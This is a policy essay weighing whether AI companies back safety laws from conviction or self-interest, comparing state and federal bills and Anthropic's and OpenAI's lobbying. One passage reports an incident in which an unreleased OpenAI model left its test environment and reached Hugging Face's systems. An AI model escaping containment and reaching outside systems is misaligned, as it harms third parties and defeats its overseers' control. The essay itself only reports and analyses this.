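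Even proof that a company truly wants a law doesn't show why it wants it. Hacker and Pierson cite a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers in which 95 percent of employers favoured automatic compensation for injured workers. Their support was genuine but also self-interested, because lawsuits over injuries were expensive and unpredictable.

### A calculation with invented numbers

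Suppose an observer starts out thinking that conviction and interest are equally likely to be a company's main motive. Something the company does should change that estimate only if one motive makes the act more likely than the other does. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of conviction afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the act under conviction ÷ chance of the act under interest)

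Suppose 80 percent of companies with real convictions would support a mild transparency law, and perhaps 60 percent of purely self-interested companies would too, since it costs little and makes them look responsible. If the odds that a company has real convictions start out even, its support for the law raises them to 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57 percent. Now suppose 30 percent of companies with convictions would delay a profitable model by six months, but only 5 percent of self-interested ones would. Starting again from even odds, such a delay raises them to 6 to 1, or 86 percent.

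| What the company does | Chance under conviction | Chance under interest | Probability of conviction (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a mild law | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Delays a profitable model | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Delays it, when the delay also wins customers | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Doesn't delay it | 70% | 95% | 42% |

The delay is strong evidence of conviction only because few self-interested companies would choose it. If delaying also impresses customers, more self-interested companies will do it, and it becomes almost as weak a sign of conviction as support for the mild law. A company's failure to delay is also weak evidence of self-interest, since most companies with convictions wouldn't delay, perhaps because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead.

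A company's support for several mild laws is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems. Three independent decisions to support such laws would raise the probability of conviction to about 70 percent. But a company with a single lobbying strategy would back all three laws, so its support for them would count as little more than one decision.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. An observer who gives conviction only a 10 percent chance reaches 40 percent after the delay, while one who starts at 90 percent reaches 98. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes this effect among readers of an essay that Amodei published in September 2026 about slowing AI development. It says that those who think Amodei is "the good AI guy" will see responsible leadership in the essay, and those who think he is a huckster will see more of the same. Neither group is necessarily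 reasoning badly. A second, independent delay would raise the first observer's estimate from 40 to 80 percent.

### Five tests

Five questions help to find evidence that is stronger than a statement of support:

1. Did the company accept a real cost?
2. Did its leaders hold the view before it paid?
3. Did its position change when its interests changed?
4. Do the details of the rule favour its author?
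5. Do firms with similar interests take different positions?

The question about cost concerns costly signals, which are acts that reveal conviction because an insincere company would find them too expensive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term more broadly to include "tying hands", meaning promises that become expensive only if the company breaks them, such as a public commitment to test its models. Such a promise costs nothing to make, so it reveals little until the company has to give something up to keep it. Money already spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost, while the cost of agreeing to continuing checks is spread over time. CSET also lists costs that a company can later reduce or recover, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

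The main problem with this test is that a company may recover its costs, because an expensive act can be an investment in reputation. Amodei says Anthropic held back an early model in 2022 and lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. A reputation for restraint may since have brought it business customers. Warnings about a product's dangers can also advertise it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they're dangerous.

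*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two further difficulties. The paper asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same difficulties apply to companies. First, a penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what powerful AI could bring later. If breaking a promise would cost a company $1 billion in lost business, the company will probably keep it while breaking it would earn $500 million, and probably won't once breaking it would earn $50 billion. An insincere company can behave well until then. Second, a company's intentions can change as new people take charge or the existing leaders come to want something else, so a signal that was honest when the company sent it may be a poor guide five years later.

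If leaders held a belief before there was money in it, the belief can't have started as a reaction to that money. The 2016 post by Clark and Amodei about the boat game is evidence of such a belief. But an early belief may no longer influence decisions, and people sometimes take up a cause because they expect it to lead to a career.

If a company's position changes with its interests while the danger stays the same, interest is the more likely explanation. Broockman recommends comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences, which can also reveal companies that praise regulation in public and fight it in private. Changes over time are harder to interpret with AI because the danger rarely stays the same for long. By the time Anthropic went from supporting transparency rules to supporting a power to block releases, both its business and its models' abilities had grown.

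The details of a company's proposal can reveal more about its motives than its general support for regulation does, especially if a proposed threshold would cover a competitor but narrowly exclude the company itself. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted. Either motive could explain this, because a sincere company would probably also propose what it already does, believing its own practice is good.

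Who eventually profits from a law is weaker evidence of motive than what its author wrote. Hacker and Pierson warn that companies adapt to laws they once opposed, or persuade officials to soften them. Companies that a law hurts may also close, leaving mostly those that it suits. So a developer that thrives under a safety law in 2035 may have fought it in 2026.

If firms with similar interests disagree, interest alone can't explain their positions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Yet OpenAI signed Microsoft's letter supporting open weights, and Anthropic didn't. That difference might come from belief, though a company gives up little by signing a letter. Such comparisons are imperfect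 because no two companies have quite the same customers, investors or lead over their rivals. A company may also stay quiet while a competitor lobbies for a law that would help them both.

### When interest shapes sincere belief

All five tests treat interest and conviction as competing explanations, but interest can also produce conviction. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reviews research on motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because the beliefs are useful or comforting. People usually form them without noticing, by giving good news full weight and explaining away bad news. Intelligence does little to prevent this. In some of the studies reviewed, people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and careful reasoning were less self-serving than others about neutral questions but more self-serving about charged ones such as gun control. Colleagues can reinforce one another's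 beliefs until a whole firm overlooks a major risk. Self-deception can even benefit people, because those who are convinced of their own sincerity are better at convincing others.

A person's job could also shape their beliefs. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. Because the debaters hadn't chosen their sides, their earlier opinions can't explain the result. People who argue a company's case for years have much longer than these debaters to persuade themselves.

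Most motivated beliefs are optimistic, however. Motivated reasoning would therefore better explain why an investor thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated than why an executive thinks his own product could cause a catastrophe. That executive would find it more comforting to believe that his company is the safest one to build it.

People also join industries whose views they already share, which economists and political scientists call selection. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed nearly 700 founders and leaders of American technology companies, most of them millionaires. As self-interest would predict, 93 percent thought it fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand is high. But of the randomly chosen half who were asked about florists raising prices on holidays, 96 percent thought that was fair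 too. Most of the public, in both parties, thought it unfair. About 60 percent of the founders also wanted the government to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes while regulating business lightly, so they were willing to support policies that would cost them money.

Computer science students at Stanford were already less favourable to regulation than biology students, before most of them had companies to protect, though the researchers acknowledge that they may have been thinking about their future careers. In *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Broockman says he is sure that self-interest accounts for at least some of the founders' views, but that their values matter too. The survey is therefore a reason not to assume that the accelerationist camp opposes rules only for profit. Similarly, people who already fear AI may seek out employers who share that fear, in which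 case their agreement with company policy is weak evidence that the company changed their minds.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, says in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that Anthropic's extra focus on safety is easy to believe in when many employees "are on track for generational wealth". He doesn't blame them for it. He mainly criticizes Anthropic's campaign against Chinese companies it accuses of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. He thinks the campaign may have begun with a genuine business concern but became regulatory capture, because Anthropic would be much more secure if the government banned those companies' models. He also sees a contradiction in Anthropic's position, since a company with technology so powerful that the government should ban open equivalents ought to be able to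 secure its own service against copying.

Lambert's point about wealth explains why staff might accept their employer's beliefs, but not why those beliefs are about safety. Karpf notes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries, so Anthropic's staff aren't the only ones who stand to make a fortune. Lambert's case against the distillation campaign also relies heavily on who would gain from it, and he takes a side himself by urging the open-model community to organise and lobby.

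Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a chief executive who sincerely thinks a careful company must stay at the frontier would also want the money from a share sale. But the same belief could be used to justify almost any profitable decision, so it makes sense to look for decisions that it couldn't justify.

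### What "mainly driven by" means

The claim that money mainly drives a company's position implies that the company would change its position if the opposite one were more profitable. If a company supports a testing law and expects to gain $20 million from it, judging its motives requires answering two hypothetical questions.

| Would it still support the law if the law cost it $20 million? | Would it still support the law if its leaders stopped believing in the danger? | Main motive |
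|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Conviction |
| No | Yes | Interest |
| Yes | Yes | Either would be enough |
| No | No | It needs both |

In the last two cases, the question of which motive is the main one has no good answer, and many companies are probably in one of those cases. A company might also accept a loss of $20 million for its principles but refuse a loss of $2 billion, so any claim about its main motive should specify the size of the reversal.

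How a company acts when its incentives reverse can help tell interest from conviction. A large customer may demand that it drop a safeguard, or a company that once led the field may fall behind and start to benefit from looser rules. Such moments would test Karpf's claim that Amodei's proposals are open to revision whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Investors who oppose AI laws could be tested by a rule that burdens the largest developers but spares the startups those investors fund. If they object to AI-specific regulation on principle, they should oppose that rule too.

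## Do AI developers' positions on laws follow their business interests?

Six large American developers have taken positions on AI laws since 2023, and most of those positions suited the company that took them. But the laws spare small developers, and much of the industry's lobbying has aimed to weaken those laws. Both facts are evidence against the simplest theory of regulatory capture, that large companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals. The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to interpret. OpenAI now says it supported laws that it once resisted, and Anthropic went from seeking a lighter bill to proposing stricter rules than any state had passed.

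The table lists positions that the companies stated or that others reported. Legislators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a rough measure of the model's power.

| Law or proposal | Main duty | Who is covered | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Follow a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down | Models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train, and some costly adaptations of models | OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Anthropic sought changes, then said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. xAI's Elon Musk was in favour |
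| EU code of practice (July 2025, voluntary) | Assess and reduce risks, usually with outside evaluators, and report incidents | Safety duties apply above 10^25 operations, or to models that EU officials designate | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused |
| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Main duties apply above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI proposed a way around it, and in 2026 asked for a stricter version |
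| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Same as SB 53 in its final form | OpenAI and Anthropic both say they supported it |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | Closely follows SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal (2026) | Hire independent evaluators every four months | Big AI developers | Anthropic split from OpenAI and Google |
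| Obernolte-Trahan draft in Congress (June 2026) | Federal oversight and incident reports, with three years of preemption | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue, and a class of large ones above $500 million | OpenAI called it "a productive step forward" |

### Whom the laws burden

SB 1047 was the only one of the state measures that might have placed a heavy burden on a young company. It had no revenue exemption, so a startup that raised enough money for a $100 million training run would have had to comply before it sold anything. Its lower tier would also have covered developers who spent at least $10 million adapting someone else's model. California and New York later replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

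A company just above the new threshold would spend the most on compliance relative to its size. Reliable cost figures are scarce, but if compliance cost $10 million a year, as in the earlier worked example, it would take 2 percent of revenue from a developer with $500 million in sales and 0.1 percent from one with $10 billion. The smaller developer would still have little reason to stay below the threshold, since about $17 million of additional sales would cover the cost.

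The penalties are also small. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." WIRED answered that training a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars, and that a handful of promising startups could arguably meet it. Both points are fair, because a startup that builds products on another company's model never reaches the compute threshold and stays exempt however much it earns, while one that wants to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic directly would soon lose its exemption.

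Although the laws give large developers little help against small ones, they could still hurt some large developers more than others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that only three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only those two companies. If that were right, Anthropic would have endorsed a law that bound two of its rivals but not itself.

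The evidence for that suspicion is weak. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, so outside estimates can miss models. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, which suggests that it expected the law to apply to it. The 10^26 figure dates back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. When Anthropic later proposed its own threshold, it chose 10^25, which would cover roughly fifteen more of the models in those estimates.

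### OpenAI's changes of position

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. In *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues survey what three labs had said by that year. They list OpenAI as supporting licensing and a global AI regulator. Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs in advance. Microsoft went further than either, asking for licences for both powerful models and the data centres that train them.

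These licences fit Stigler's theory better than any law in the table, since officials could deny them to newcomers. If OpenAI wanted protection from competitors, we would expect it to fight for this proposal. But it didn't make licensing a condition of supporting later bills, and it next sought fewer obligations. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose models shouldn't be considered inherently high-risk.

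In August 2024 OpenAI sent Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a letter opposing the bill and supporting federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024). Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports the letter's main argument, that a state law could drive away talent and that only a "clear federal framework" would keep America ahead of China. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule.

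In March 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested to Insurance Journal (2025) that companies could receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules, in return for voluntarily letting a federal institute review their models. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed up to other frameworks, such as the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code, and said in the letter, which PYMNTS quotes, that it was the first US company to do so.

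When it published the letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". Union Carbide had made much the same argument about chemicals. The concern is reasonable, and the EU code covers more models and more kinds of harm than SB 53 does. But the code is voluntary, as were the federal agreements, so California would have been giving up its own requirements in return for promises it couldn't enforce.

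Self-interest explains OpenAI's record on actual bills well through 2025, but its conduct in 2026 is less simple. In April it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was very weak and unlikely to pass. By May, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, which included mandatory audits. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode and a regular critic of the company, was "pleasantly surprised", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

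Politico also reports that the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing, so Lehane fell back on persuading enough states to pass matching safety laws acceptable to the industry. He calls this "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that states should agree on safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and warned against "policy creep" beyond them. A company that couldn't stop state laws would have good reason to standardise them. American business groups behaved similarly over Medicare.

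But OpenAI could have settled for the transparency rules that California and New York had already passed, and audits go further. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act required audits, but the requirement was dropped in negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A tech lobby also fought the Illinois audits, this time without OpenAI or Anthropic. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reports.

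In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by adding monitoring during training and stronger cybersecurity rules. Alex Goryachev (2026) connects the request to an incident the month before, when an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also wants developers to notify any organisation whose security their models break through, a rule that would have applied to its own accident. The timing is consistent with two explanations: OpenAI may have learned from its mistake, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation and make its rivals disclose similar mistakes.

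Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, completed the change in September by calling for mandatory national safety rules. He endorsed four more California bills, admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and credited the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. That is accurate for SB 315 but overstates OpenAI's support for SB 53. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI had asked for an alternative way to comply and hadn't publicly supported the bill.

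### Anthropic's path to mandatory testing

Anthropic also asked for more regulation in 2023 than it did over the next two years. Wei and his colleagues record that it supported eventually making evaluations mandatory. When California proposed binding safety duties in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop most of the enforcement that would apply before harm occurred and instead hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. Legislators accepted many of its changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but that "we are not certain of this", as quoted in THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

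Anthropic's record on the RAISE Act is also mixed. In June 2025 Jack Clark publicly warned that the bill's fines were a risk to smaller companies, though the version then before the governor covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. New York later cut the bill back and brought it into line with SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed in September 2025, as KQED reported. Amodei now lists the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

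In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed laws risked creating useless paperwork while missing the real problem. Transparency, he argues, would produce the evidence for better laws later. He thinks that evidence arrived in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities alarmed governments. He now wants the government to be able to block a model's release.

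In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, a less flattering account, Lansing (2026) writes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, endorsed the far weaker SB 53, and doesn't want regulation "taken out of its own hands". "Opposed" is too strong for the August letter, though it is closer to the company's stance a month earlier. Lansing's account is better supported on the pattern through 2025, when Anthropic favoured strong rules in principle but lighter ones once legislators had written a bill.

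The June 2026 proposal breaks that pattern. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require the following of large developers:

- They would test their models for dangers in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
- They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
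- Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to start engaging an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's own risk assessment.
- If a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluation was missing or inadequate, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

The framework is more tentative about that last power than Amodei's essay is. It offers legislators a range of options. Under one, the agency would have to go to court before imposing any penalty. Under another, it could act only on the evaluator's finding or a specific failure by the developer, not on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic says governments could begin with a "lighter-touch model". Such limits protect companies from arbitrary officials, but they also mean that support for the framework isn't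 necessarily support for a strong regulator.

The proposal would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a wealthy newcomer with almost no sales, or a company that gave its models away. This makes sense for safety, since an unprofitable model can be just as dangerous as a profitable one, but it would also burden the rivals that might overtake Anthropic. Small developers, including most startups, would be exempt.

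Another provision would give developers channels for reporting distillation of their models to the government and to one another, which would help companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does. But the framework also says that complying with federal rules should not give a developer any immunity from lawsuits. A company designing a law in its own interest would probably have asked for that immunity, as OpenAI did in 2025.

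Lansing also quotes the papers Anthropic filed for its share sale, in which the company warns investors that the rules it advocates could raise its compliance costs or "slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic has acknowledged that the rules could hurt its business, but lawyers put every conceivable risk into such filings, so the warning doesn't show that it expects to lose money from regulation.

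Wealth may make a company more tolerant of regulation, but it clearly doesn't make a company ask for it. Google, Microsoft and Meta were far richer than Anthropic in 2024, and OpenAI was bigger too, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 more strongly than Anthropic did. A critic could say that Anthropic came to like strict rules once it could afford them, since it grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, but that explanation should apply even better to companies that could afford them all along.

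### Similar companies, different positions

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful companies to compare because both train closed models and sell access to them. In April 2026, OpenAI was backing the Illinois bill that would limit liability, while Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261. That bill would have required safety and child-protection plans, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

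The two companies had different amounts at stake in what looks like a difference of principle. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, while Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults, so liability for harm to children would have cost Anthropic much less. OpenAI did later endorse a California bill requiring audits and age checks for companion chatbots that children use, and said the bill built on protections OpenAI already had.

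The disagreement in Massachusetts is harder to explain by differences between the companies' businesses. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagree about a proposal to make big developers hire evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. All three would have to pay for the evaluations. OpenAI says it supports independent audits in Massachusetts but would rather leave technical assessments of models to federal experts. Anthropic may find the evaluations cheaper because it already works with outside evaluators, but so does OpenAI.

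Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a different kind of regulator, an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Hassabis proposed the same soon afterwards. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, writes that this body would verify "independent, voluntary audits". According to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, developers would certify their own models before a major release, and auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own procedures. An industry that funds its regulator and writes the procedures auditors check has obvious opportunities to capture that regulator. Google's proposed body may still be quicker to set up than a new agency.

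Meta is the most consistent opponent among the six. Mark Zuckerberg rejects government review before release and says that a delay of "even by a month" could make America lose its lead. Under his alternative, as Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, companies would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. He doesn't mention external audits. This position suits Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and has less to gain than Anthropic from a reputation for careful models. It is also close to what Meta's chief scientist argued in 2023, so the company's position hasn't obviously changed with its business circumstances.

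Musk's support for SB 1047 fits the economic theory worst. In 2024 xAI was a newcomer trying to catch up, and newcomers have reason to oppose rules that favour established companies. Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, which makes conviction plausible. But he was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, whose business the bill would have constrained. xAI's support for regulation also had limits, since a year later it accepted the safety chapter of the EU code but refused the chapters on transparency and copyright.

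### The dispute over preemption

Any company that sells across the United States would save money by following one law instead of fifty. If business interest alone decided their positions, all large AI developers would want federal law to preempt state laws, especially if the federal law were weak.

Federal preemption would save developers less on frontier safety compliance than talk of a "patchwork" implies. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, and stops cities and counties from adding their own AI rules. A developer that complies in one state has already done most of the work for the others. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes an emerging patchwork, and Illinois does add an audit requirement.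 But much of preemption's benefit to developers would now come from blocking stricter laws that states haven't passed yet, such as the Massachusetts proposal.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation shows how much the company cares about preempting state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption "far more fully" than the methods, thresholds and assessors needed for testing. If Congress adopted the blueprint as written, it could override state laws long before anyone was ready to test a model. OpenAI has since said that states should keep acting until Congress does.

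Without waiting for Congress, the Trump administration issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Technology companies have lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but in late November one of their trade groups was still pressing Congress for a single set of rules.

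Anthropic shares some of the industry's concern about inconsistent state rules. In his 2025 article opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei said he was "sympathetic" to that concern and proposed a federal transparency standard, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. The 2026 framework sets much stricter conditions for overriding state laws. Under the framework, Congress should do so only if federal law meets or exceeds the strongest measures Anthropic proposes, and only on the subjects that the federal law covers. States would otherwise keep their full authority, and people could still sue under state law.

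Critics can fairly object that Anthropic has made its own proposal the standard that Congress must meet, and the company has since drafted its own federal bill. But the condition leaves Anthropic exposed to new state laws and to lawsuits that preemption could have spared it, which is hard to explain as a way of saving money. Anthropic gives up little by keeping this condition while Congress is deadlocked. It would give up much more if Congress were about to pass a weak law that overrode the states, because it would then have to campaign against a bill that would lower its own costs.

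## What does Anthropic's draft federal bill show?

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passes a very strong federal law. By September its representatives were showing a few congressional offices a confidential draft bill that would override parts of those laws and make it hard for officials to stop a dangerous model. Safety advocates, who often side with Anthropic, called the draft weaker than a bill already before Congress. Because Anthropic didn't write the draft for the public, we can use it to compare what the company says to different audiences, as Broockman recommends.

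### The leak and the company's reply

The competing bill came from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the pair's 269-page June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It has six sponsors, three from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). In September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

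Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had welcomed OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out over its safety concerns. Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026) objected to AI companies writing their own laws at all, which would apply to a strict draft too.

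Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

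On 7 December Amodei said that he had never read the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said his team had exceeded its task by producing a complete document, and that the draft's preemption language was too broad. He described it as less than a formal bill, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's defence in October. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed and that he would join the lobbying himself.

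If Amodei didn't read the draft, it shows little about his motives but still shows something about the company's, because employees can write their employer's interests into a bill without anyone telling them to.

### How the draft compares with the FRONTIER Act

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Same figures, also with an imminent risk |
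| Listed causes | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft or assault by a model acting without human oversight |
| Who can block it | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The commerce secretary, with court review later |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | The biggest developers must use licensed ones |
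| Report of an imminent danger | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment | Within 72 hours of identifying the danger |
| State rules overridden | Safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, plus any power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Power to write new standards | None | Commerce must issue rules within 180 days and review some of them every year |

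Anthropic's draft and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are close on two points that news reports emphasized, the blocking threshold and developers being allowed to pay their evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) listed both points. The two bills use the same threshold of $1 billion and 50 people, which Cimino says Anthropic copied from California law. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers pay their annual auditors, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Mowshowitz thinks incidents like the one at Hugging Face have strengthened the case for a lower threshold, and that argument counts against both bills.

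They differ most on **the power to block a model**. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip both if there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery and can last 45 days. During that period, the developer can ask for a hearing within the secretary's own department, but it can go to court only to argue that the law is unconstitutional. The secretary can then issue a renewable 90-day order, which a judge can overturn only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying costs up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order.

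Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to make its own detailed case to a judge before blocking a model, whatever an evaluator had already found. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The FRONTIER Act also includes a model's benefits in the standard that evaluators apply to a developer's safety measures, but not in the test for an emergency order.

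Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He wants officials to block the model first and defend the decision in court soon after.

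Both sides have a point about the harm a mistake could do. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from one model would lose about $1.2 billion if the secretary wrongly blocked it for 45 days. But if the model were helping someone make a biological weapon, even a few days' delay in court could be far worse. A law could reduce both dangers by allowing an immediate order and requiring a judge to review it within days, which neither bill does.

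Anthropic's draft also has much looser **rules for evaluators**. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this for developers that earn more than $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. These developers would have to hire evaluators that Commerce has licensed and found independent of the industry, and the evaluators would report to Commerce at least twice a year. Smaller frontier developers would need only a yearly audit by a firm that needs no license.

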